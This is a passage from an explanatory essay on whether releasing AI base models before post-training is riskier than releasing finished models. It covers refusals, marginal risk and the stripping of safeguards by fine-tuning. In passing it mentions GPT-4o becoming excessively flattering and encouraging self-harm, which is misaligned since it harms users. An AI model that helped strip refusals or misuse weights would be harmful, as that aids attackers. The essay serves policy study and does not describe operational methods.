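# Governing base models: the risk of releasing AI models before post-training

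## What a base model is and how it is finished

A base model is a large language model that its developer has so far trained only to predict text. Later training, which makes a model follow instructions, reason at length, use tools or refuse harmful requests, is called post-training. Nearly every chatbot and coding agent began as a base model. Some developers keep their base models private, while others publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone with enough hardware can download the model and develop it further. Finishing a base model means post-training or otherwise adapting it until it is useful for some task. A finisher is any person or group, other than the original developer, that does this. People disagree about whether publishing an unfinished model is safer than publishing a finished one.

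Trinity Large, a model of about 400 billion parameters from the American company Arcee AI, is a good example because the company published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from several points along a single training run. The January 2026 announcement, Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, covered three. TrueBase was saved after the run had processed 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Base was saved at the end of the run, after 17 trillion tokens, and Preview is the same model after light post-training for chat. A fourth checkpoint, Thinking, followed in April.

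### Predicting the next word

Pretraining uses an enormous collection of web pages, books, academic papers and computer code. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the aim is to maximize the sum over t of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). This objective does not reward the model for answering questions or for telling the truth.

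Good textbooks sometimes print a wrong solution and then explain the mistake. In *Position*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) report finding such passages in an open pretraining corpus, including one on a common error in supply-and-demand analysis. A base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may therefore be doing what its training rewarded. This makes its failures on a test hard to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge, or the prompt may have resembled a document in which a wrong answer was likely.

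The effect appears even with a harmless question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares the company's base model, GPT-3, with InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions. Given a prompt to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 produced more requests of the same kind, to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon and took pictures. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random webpage. Webpages often list one exercise for children after another.

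Users can steer a base model in the same way. If someone writes out three questions with their answers, and then a fourth question, the likeliest next line is a fourth answer. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and it works up to a point. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people compare outputs of the largest InstructGPT model with those of GPT-3. The judges preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples.

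Developers routinely test base models this way. The model card for the earliest checkpoint, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, lists the number of worked examples beside each score. Although TrueBase had no instruction training, it solved 80% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, when given eight worked examples before each question.

### What the later stages add

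Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training, called mid-training, in which the model continues to predict text, but from more carefully selected data. The term has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), which uses it for any phase between the other two. This phase is usually shorter than pretraining, with a higher share of code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. For example, the larger model in Olmo 3, a family from the Allen Institute for AI with fully published training data, had roughly 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of mid-training.

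Mid-training strengthens particular skills and prepares the model for later training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) isolated its effect in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training very small models (100 million parameters) on artificial arithmetic problems, which let them control exactly what each stage contained. With the same amount of computing, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. The size of this effect may not carry over to large models.

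Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects pairs of instructions and good responses, puts a marker where each response begins, and trains the model on them with the same next-token objective as before, except that only the response tokens count towards the training loss. Because a good response always follows the marker in these examples, the model learns to predict one there, and so begins to answer instructions. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 training prompts for this step. The examples have since become more elaborate. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a data mix for Trinity Preview that included recordings of whole coding sessions, with the edits, tool calls and test results.

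Preference training comes next in many recipes. People, or models standing in for them, compare two or more responses to one prompt, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Ouyang and colleagues did this indirectly, by training a second model to predict which output the judges would prefer and using its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Among the replies a model could give, the honest, clear or polite ones become more frequent, depending on what the judges were told to favour.

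The newest large addition to post-training is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results software can check. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used it as the last of three post-training steps for a model that writes out long chains of reasoning. They also applied it directly to the base model, without fine-tuning first.

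Researchers disagree about how much post-training creates new abilities and how much it brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. OpenAI argued in 2022 that its training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found that either view can be right, depending on the problems. On problems like those covered in pretraining, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to succeed on its first attempt but did not help it solve more problems within 128 attempts. On somewhat harder problems, it did help the model solve more within 128 attempts, provided the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do.

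### Where refusals come from

OpenAI noted in its 2022 post that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to misuse, because it will also follow instructions to produce something unsafe, and concluded that such models must learn to refuse some requests. Models still learn this mostly in post-training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports an experiment on two models with the same architecture, pretraining text and post-training, apart from the safety component. One learned to refuse, and the other learned to give the most helpful answer within safety limits. A developer can thus replace one safety policy with another without changing the base model.

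*Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused about 3% of harmless requests. In two of the models, chat training strengthened a refusal mechanism that was already present. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training text predates ChatGPT, did not fit this pattern, so newer base models may learn to refuse from chatbot transcripts on the web. The base models' refusals are an accident of their training data, and nobody designed them as a safeguard.

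A few researchers want to build safety in during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes rewriting web pages that scored as significantly harmful into dialogues in which an assistant declines to help, and adding these to the pretraining data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that the success rate of attacks on a base model fell from 9.89% to 2.92%, and to 1.01% in a variant, with a related method that trains the model to reflect on safety during pretraining. These efforts remain exceptions, and it is fair to assume that most published base models don't reliably refuse harmful requests.

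### "Base" is a matter of degree

Arcee AI released TrueBase because, according to its announcement, most base releases have "some instruction data baked in". The company's own full base model seems to be an example. Its model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, lists "None" for instruction data. Yet the technical report by Sirovatka and colleagues describes a stage of about 117 billion tokens that taught the model to handle longer documents and included instruction-style data meant to preserve its ability to follow instructions. The card counts this stage as part of the checkpoint, so the two accounts conflict. The technical report is the more detailed of the two.

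Even TrueBase is less pure than its name suggests. The training data for Trinity Large included about 6.5 trillion tokens of synthetic web text, which the data supplier DatologyAI produced by rephrasing existing pages, in part by turning them into question-and-answer pairs. Sirovatka and colleagues report that each phase of pretraining drew on the same mixture, with more mathematics and code in the later phases, so a good deal of this text must have reached the model before the 10-trillion-token mark. The text is not instruction data in the strict sense, but it does make the model more likely to follow a question with an answer.

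Other developers deliberately include the kinds of data used in post-training when they train the base model. About 6% of the Olmo 3 mid-training mix was instruction data and about 8% was worked reasoning, which Ettinger and colleagues included to prepare the model for post-training. They removed the usual chat markers and joined the messages with blank lines, so the data still looks like plain text. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that recent coding models, including GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next, are mid-trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of software agents at work. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot rule out that newer base models such as Llama were also trained on the output of other language models, whereas the training data of OpenAI's older davinci-002 is relatively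 free of such text.

The four Trinity checkpoints show how gradual the passage is. The last row draws on the card for the reasoning version, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*.

| Checkpoint | Pretraining tokens | What it had beyond early pretraining | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueBase | 10 trillion | Nothing | 52% | 41% |
| Base | 17 trillion | Mid-training, longer documents | 66% | 44% |
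| Preview | 17 trillion | Also fine-tuning and a short spell of reinforcement learning | 75% | 63% |
| Thinking | 17 trillion | Longer post-training for reasoning and tool use | 83% | 76% |

MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard science questions. The scores are only roughly comparable, since developers test base models with worked examples in the prompt and finished models in other ways. On MMLU-Pro, the score changed more between the two base checkpoints than at any later step. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the larger change came later, from 24% for Preview to 96% for Thinking. Atkins (2026), in *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, attributes the new release to two months of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no new pretraining. A rule that applied to "base models" would have to specify which of these stages it meant.

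### Other models that do not refuse

A base model is different from a helpful-only model, though the two are easily confused. A helpful-only model has been through post-training and follows instructions well, so it will explain the moon landing if asked about it. But its developer trained it to comply with every request, however harmful. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* explains that such models matter for testing dangerous abilities in biology or computer security, where an ordinary model would often refuse to answer and testers would not see what it can do.

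Someone with access to a finished model's weights can remove the refusals its developer trained into it. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* defines the safety gap as the difference between what an open model will refuse and what it can do without its safeguards, and reports that the dangerous abilities behind this gap grow with size in Llama 3 models. Such a model is more convenient for a would-be misuser than a base model, because the work of making it useful is already done. The fair comparison for a base release may therefore be a chat model already in circulation with its refusals removed, rather than one whose refusals still work.

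### How weights reach other people

The simplest way to release a base model is to publish it openly. Arcee put TrueBase online under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. A developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Developers differ in how much they release. Ettinger and colleagues published every intermediate checkpoint of Olmo 3 along with the data and code, and they note that the comparable Qwen 3 model of 32 billion parameters has no released base version.

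Theft gives fewer people access to a model's files than public release does, but the thief chooses which files to take. A company that sells only a carefully finished chatbot still has the base model on its servers, and perhaps a helpful-only version for testing.

With hosted fine-tuning, the weights stay on the developer's machines. A customer uploads training examples, the developer's system trains a private copy of the model, and the customer uses the result over the internet. The customer gets much of the benefit of altering the weights, but the developer can inspect the examples, monitor how people use the model and close the account. The developer loses these controls if the weights are released openly or stolen.

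### An enabling intermediate

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in ordinary cold tablets, does little harm to people who take it for a cold. But it is also a starting material for methamphetamine, so American pharmacies keep it behind the counter, limit how much each customer can buy and record the sale. It is an enabling intermediate, meaning something that does little harm as it stands but shortens the path to something harmful. Regulators of biology deal with comparable cases among precursors and fragments of pathogens. A base model is more awkward to regulate than a box of tablets because a finisher can use it any number of times and pass on a perfect copy.

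Whether a base model belongs in this category depends on how much of the work is already done and how hard the rest is. Arcee's card for TrueBase supports either answer. The company lists two limitations: fine-tuning the model requires substantial compute and expertise, and the model is not aligned for safety. It also lists fine-tuning for particular domains as an intended use. Should developers and regulators treat the release of such a model as a lower risk, because it is hard to use, or as the release of a more dangerous intermediate, because it does not dependably refuse harmful requests and others can finish it?

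## Three views of how risky a base model is

In July 2026, American technology companies argued publicly over whether their government should restrict open weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. More than 270 companies and organizations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open-weight models. The signatories include Arcee AI and EleutherAI, a research group that has published base models for years. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own statement.

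Neither text discusses base models separately, but the wider debate suggests three views of their risk. One is that a base model is less risky than a finished model, because it is hard to use and better models are already available. Another is that it is more dangerous to release, because it doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests and whoever finishes it decides what it is for. The third is that its risk should be judged, regardless of its unfinished state, by the most capable model someone could realistically turn it into, counting only what that would add to existing models.

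Each of the three views combines arguments that people have made separately, mostly about open-weight models in general. Nobody prominent seems to have defended any of the views as a whole for base models specifically.

### A lower risk

A base model is a poor assistant for someone who wants help with something harmful. Arcee AI warns that its base model TrueBase may show "raw or unstable behaviors" and describes it as a foundation for research. The passages in its training data were at most 8,192 tokens long, which is short for work with many steps, and the model was not trained to use tools or carry out plans.

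A base model also lacks a chat window, which makes it harder to use. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between a model that is available, meaning anyone may download it, and one that is accessible, meaning people can actually use it. They argue that simple interfaces have made models much easier to use for people outside the AI field, including malicious people with little computer literacy. By this standard, a base model published as a set of weights is available but hardly accessible.

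Running a very large model is expensive too. For Llama 3.1 405B, which is about the size of Trinity Large, Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the graphics processors alone cost $200,000 or more, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, concludes that serving and fine-tuning the largest open models takes so much compute and expertise that the risk of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

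However, the cost of hardware is a reason to worry less about large models in general, because a finished model of the same size needs the same processors. The additional barrier with a base model is the skill and labour needed to finish it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards from finished open models. But it adds that highly motivated malicious actors are a concern, and those are the people most likely to make the effort.

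Supporters of openness also point to earlier alarms. In April 2026, after Anthropic announced a model with unusual hacking ability, Nathan Lambert published *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* in his newsletter, Interconnects. He recalls that people discussed open weights as extremely dangerous when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2 was a base model, and it now looks harmless. That example is a fair warning against panic, but it is weak evidence about Trinity Large, which has more than 200 times as many parameters.

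Base models are also useful for research. They are the natural control in experiments on post-training, and few developers release a clean one. Arcee AI says TrueBase lets researchers study what a model learned "from the data alone", before chat formatting or preference training. In an earlier piece for Interconnects, Lambert called the release of true base models one of the great things Arcee does.

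It is less clear how much safety research depends on the largest models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* that open weights speed up safety work outside the big companies. A reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Greenblatt answered that people do use 70-billion-parameter models, but agreed that this was quite uncertain. If the reader is right, the research case for release is strong for small base models but rather weaker for one with 400 billion parameters.

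### Marginal risk and the NTIA report

The claim that a base release adds little risk relies on the idea of marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned this idea into a procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes in six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that would exist without open models. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk that releasing the weights would add, assesses how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

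The 2024 paper applied this procedure to two kinds of misuse, and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake intimate images of real people. The judgement about software may no longer hold. As Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recounts, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, and open models tend to catch up with closed ones within months. The 2024 paper also warns that the procedure cannot settle a release decision alone, because it does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

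The idea reached government the same year. In October 2023 President Biden had ordered a report on powerful models with widely available weights, and the job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The agency received 332 public comments. Many commenters, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and civil liberties groups, asked it to focus on marginal risk. NTIA published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* in July 2024.

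NTIA's chapter on method, *Background*, sets three conditions for a risk to count as marginal. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must also be greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines. And it must be greater than the risk from models whose weights are already public.

TrueBase, as published, would probably fail the last condition. It scored 52% on the MMLU-Pro test, while Arcee AI reports 80.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, a finished model with open weights that was already available. A malicious user who wanted a capable model would have had little reason to choose TrueBase. This is the best argument for treating a base release as low risk, but it rests on comparing an unfinished model with a finished one. Arcee AI's reasoning model, built from the same training run, later reached 83%.

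NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act, if necessary by restricting access. Supporters of open weights often mention only the finding that the evidence did not justify restrictions. The agency also wrote that, even under marginal analysis, the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it "wise to distribute an unsafe open model."

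NTIA also saw a problem with waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models after release, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only once people had downloaded it. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA conceded that marginal risk is extremely difficult to quantify, even with a perfect forecast of what models will be able to do. President Trump rescinded the order behind the report in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025), but developers still use the report's way of reasoning.

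### A more dangerous intermediate

The opposing view starts with the expensive work that a release gives away. Arcee AI says it spent $20 million in total on Trinity Large and three smaller models, and that pretraining Trinity Large took 33 days on 2,048 processors. Anyone who post-trains the released model gets the result of that work for free. NTIA observed that customizing a model takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training one, and that the gap will probably widen. It added that this lowers the barrier for harmful uses as well as useful ones.

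Whoever finishes training a base model also chooses its purpose. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) says that people can tune open weights for almost anything, "from a customer service bot to an automated cyberattack". *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. It also cites language models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

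A developer cannot take back a model's weights once it has released them. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. When outsiders found in 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and that it encouraged self-harm, the company returned users to the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Tse and colleagues point out that a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later. These are reasons for caution over any open release, including that of a post-trained model.

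The permanence of a release matters more for a base model because nobody knows at the time what people will make of it. Ordinary tests measure the model as it stands, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warns that testing a model's responses to prompts does not let auditors assess what it could do after modification. Most of a base model's modification comes after release. Trinity's Preview version scored 24% on AIME, and longer post-training of the same pretrained weights raised that to 96%, so anyone who judged the weights by Preview's score would have badly underestimated them. Post-training methods also improve, so someone in 2028 will be able to apply that year's methods to weights published in 2026.

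There is a theoretical reason to expect such jumps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. If most post-training works this way, the base model already contains most of the abilities that someone post-training it would want.

In a July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He also says that developers have great difficulty applying guardrails to open models and cannot withdraw the weights once they are released. He nevertheless opposes a ban on open weights and calls open-weights models without dangerous capabilities a public good. In August 2026, Scott Alexander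 looked for whoever was leading the campaign against open weights and found nobody who admitted to leading it, as he describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

The missing refusals add less risk than this view suggests, because a finished open model may not keep its refusals either. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open language models to do this. The original refusals still stop people who do not know about these copies or do not bother to find one, but they do little against a determined group.

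If safeguards are easy to remove, there is less difference in risk between releasing a base model and releasing a finished one. People who stress how easily safeguards can be removed would therefore need to show that a base model is a better starting point for harmful work than a finished model with its refusals removed, which experiments could test.

### Rating the finished form

Developers of open models have moved towards a different approach, attacking their own models before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious party "could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning". The company trained hostile versions of gpt-oss-120b and found that they did not reach its High level of risk. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance open models' abilities in biology, and found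 that on most tests another open model already scored about as well.

Thinking Machines went through similar steps in 2026 for two open models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company reasons that refusals are not a durable safeguard because users can strip out safety training. It therefore made helpful-only versions, tested them on dangerous tasks, and found nothing beyond what existing open models could do. It called that finding "important but not sufficient", and also asked whether the models would make harmful abilities meaningfully easier to use.

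Scientific bodies and government testers both want tests that include malicious fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to cover it, and the UK AI Security Institute calls such tests a crucial step. Even Amodei and the signatories of the July letter hold similar views on testing. The letter asks for "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation", and Amodei wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to determine how much risk openness adds.

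OpenAI and Thinking Machines were both testing models they had already finished. If their reasoning were applied to a base model, the missing chat training would be nearly irrelevant, because the risk would depend on the finished product. The developer would also have to finish the model, or pay someone to, before it could say what others might achieve by finishing it. A base release normally avoids that work. The extra effort might have been modest for Arcee AI, which was post-training Trinity anyway, but a university group that publishes a base model for research may have no plans to post-train it.

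The approach depends partly on judging who could realistically finish training the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI used its most effective internal methods to estimate what the most sophisticated actors could do. Few criminals have comparable methods, so a model that stays below the danger threshold in such a test is probably safe from less capable actors for now. If a model crosses the threshold, the result is much less informative, because perhaps only a few laboratories could reproduce it.

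The other is the baseline. Özcan and colleagues object that comparing a release with existing models relies on "a moving target". *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines that developers often blur. They can compare a model with the technology of, say, 2023, or with the most dangerous models already available. Suppose five developers in turn each release a model that scores two points higher than the last on some scale of harmful ability. Each can truthfully report a small increase over existing models, but together they have added ten points.

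GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes this as a "boiling frog" effect. It also warns that a company may misjudge a rival's model and relax its own safeguards for no good reason. A sensible developer would report both the gap to current models, which shows what one release changes, and the gap to 2023, which shows the combined effect of all releases since then.

### A simple comparison

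A small calculation can show where the views part. For any release,

added harm = N × (a − b)

where N is the number of hostile actors able to bring the model to use, a is the ability each of them reaches with it, and b is the ability each already has from existing models and other sources. If a is no greater than b, the release adds nothing.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people would use a model for a particular harm if they could. Existing open models, with their refusals removed, bring each of them to 60 points on a scale of ability. A developer has a new model whose post-trained version would bring them to 70. Someone skilled at post-training who started from the base model and trained it only for the harmful task would reach 72.

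Only 20 of the 1,000 people can finish the base model, so releasing it adds 20 × (72 − 60) = 240 units of harm. Removing refusals from the finished model is much easier, and altered copies soon circulate, so 400 people, including those 20, can use that release. It adds 400 × (70 − 60) = 4,000 units. If the developer releases both, the 20 use the base model and the other 380 use the finished one, which adds 240 + 3,800 = 4,040 units.

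The lower-risk view is right on these numbers. The base release does 6% of the harm of the finished release, and publishing both raises total harm by only 1% over publishing the finished model alone. But other inputs reverse the ranking.

| What changes | Base release | Finished release | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 240 | 4,000 | 4,040 |
| A finisher shares a copy of the base model's finished form that 400 people can run | 4,800 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
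| Only 10 people can remove the refusals | 240 | 100 | 240 |
| Existing models already bring everyone to 70 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Sharing makes the largest difference because only one person has to do the difficult part. Tse and colleagues observe that a single modification can give many users access to an altered model. In the example, the base release leads to more harm than the finished one once 334 people have the shared copy. But sharing reverses the ranking only if the base model is the better starting point. If the same finisher could have reached 72 by starting from the finished release, that release would lead to 4,800 units of harm, the same as the base release.

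Durable refusals would also make the finished release the safer one. If fewer than 24 people could remove them, that release would add less than 240. No developer's refusals are that durable today, and judging by the thousands of altered models already online, the number of people who could remove them is probably closer to 400 than to 24. More durable refusals would make finished open models safer and base models look worse by comparison.

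In the last row of the table, other models have caught up. The finished release adds nothing, because everyone can already do as well with existing models. The base release still adds a little, because the 20 finishers can make it slightly more capable than any model in circulation. Both amounts are tiny compared with those in the first row, and both would be zero if existing models reached 72.

The formula also treats every point of ability as equally harmful, whoever has it, and this may be its worst simplification. Twenty organized people with a laboratory may do more damage with one extra point than hundreds of amateurs. In the original example, a point in a skilled finisher's hands would have to count 95 times as much as a point in anyone else's for the base release to be as risky as the finished release. The ratio is that high because the same 20 people can also use the finished release.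 It seems far too high for fraud, but it might not be for a pandemic.

Real estimates of N are hardly more reliable than the invented ones. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of those expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. He says the figure depends heavily on how many bioterrorists are at least slightly competent. He also guesses that removing virology from the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, partly by making the models more annoying to misuse. If inconvenience matters that much, the inconvenience of using a base model should reduce the risk somewhat too.

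Alexander is less worried. He notes that the median attack by non-state actors in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, which would give governments time to react. But he concedes that attacks are so rare, and progress so fast, that governments might get no warning. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, reports that AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major attack as a credible concern.

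### Questions that divide the views

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much weight to give research or the freedom to own one's tools. But a good deal of it is about facts, and answers to these questions should change people's minds:

- How much dangerous ability can someone get from a base model without finishing it? A user who samples a hundred answers and can recognize the good one may need no assistant at all.
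- What does finishing cost, and how many people with harmful aims could do it or pay for it? The lower-risk view needs this number to be small.
- Is a base model a better starting point for harmful work than a finished model with its refusals removed? If it is not, a finished open release is at least as dangerous as a base release of the same model, and publishing the base version as well adds almost nothing.
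- How often do finishers share what they make? One generous finisher can cancel most of the protection that difficulty provides.
- Can a developer build refusals, or gaps in a model's knowledge, that survive determined fine-tuning?
- What do existing open models already allow, with their refusals removed and in the hands of someone competent? Every estimate of marginal risk depends on this baseline, which changes with each release.
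- Does harm grow steadily with ability, or does it jump once a model can guide someone through the whole of a dangerous task? If it jumps, a few skilled finishers could matter more than a large number of casual users.

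## How much ability a base model already has

The view that a base model is a dangerous intermediate product relies partly on the idea that post-training only brings out what the model learned in pretraining. The best-known statement of this idea is in the 2023 paper LIMA, for which researchers fine-tuned a base model on about 1,000 carefully chosen examples and got a capable chatbot. LIMA proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining and that later training mostly teaches it a style of answering.

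That was a reasonable conclusion about chatbots that answered everyday questions, but LIMA came out before developers began large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Trinity's large gain on AIME from longer post-training looks like more than a change of style. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether such gains reflect new ability or more reliable use of ability the base model already had.

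### Counting the tries

A test that scores only a model's first answer can't settle this, because a model may be able to solve a problem but rarely do so. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

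A model that rarely solves a problem on the first try will usually produce a correct answer if someone keeps asking. If it has a 2% chance of success on each try, it has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and about a 92% chance in 128.

A benchmark score is an average over problems, so the ranking of two models can reverse when they get more tries at each problem. For example, on a benchmark of 100 problems, model A might have a 2% chance of solving each problem per try, while model B has a 50% chance on 60 of them and never solves the other 40. With one try, B scores 30% and A scores 2%. With 128 tries, B scores 60% and A scores 92%. If reinforcement learning turned A into B, it would make the model far more useful but reduce the number of problems it could ever solve.

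### Base models that overtake their successors

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with versions trained by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. They used six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to competition problems (AIME 2024), and gave each model up to 1,024 tries per problem. The trained versions solved more problems on the first try, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then passed them. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at 128 tries.

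They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it during training. The table gives its scores on held-out problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and on the easier MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 try | Omni-MATH, 256 tries | MATH500, 1 try | MATH500, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
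| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first-try score on MATH500 more than doubled, while the score with 256 tries, which measures how many problems the model could solve at all, hardly moved. That finding holds up well, but the narrowing is less dramatic than the paper's summary suggests. All six reinforcement learning methods that Yue and colleagues tried finished slightly above the base model on MATH500 at 256 tries.

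Yue and colleagues checked whether a base model given hundreds of tries at a math problem was just guessing the right number. They read the reasoning behind its correct answers to 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems, those it got right less than 5% of the time, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved.

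*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Even before reinforcement learning, the model solved all 29 when it had 64 tries at each. Much of the gain from a short training run came from better formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

This evidence is limited in two ways. Yue and colleagues also tested coding and visual problems, but they started from models that had already been post-trained, so only their mathematics results concern base models. Most of the work also uses Qwen models, which Zhang and colleagues note respond much better to reinforcement learning than Llama models do, probably because of Qwen's mid-training. A base model already trained on many worked solutions has more ability for anyone to bring out.

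### Getting more from one answer

Asking a base model the same question 128 times is clumsy. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests whether a base model, with a single answer and no further training, can match a model trained with reinforcement learning. Karan and Du reasoned that if reinforcement learning mostly makes likely solutions more likely, then drawing answers from the base model differently should have a similar effect.

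The usual adjustment is to lower the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour the likelier token at each step. Karan and Du instead weighted each complete answer by its probability raised to a power, which favours answers that are likely as a whole. Suppose a model starts a solution with opening A 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. It starts with opening B the other 60% of the time, then picks evenly among three endings, so each complete answer has probability 0.2. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose B even more often. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers gives A a weight of 0.16 and B a total of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so A becomes the more likely opening. The method therefore favours openings that lead to one likely answer over those that lead to many less likely ones.

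Nobody can compute these weights for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximated them. Their program repeatedly regenerates part of a draft and keeps either the new version or the old one, depending largely on the probability the model assigns to each. This takes nearly nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems.

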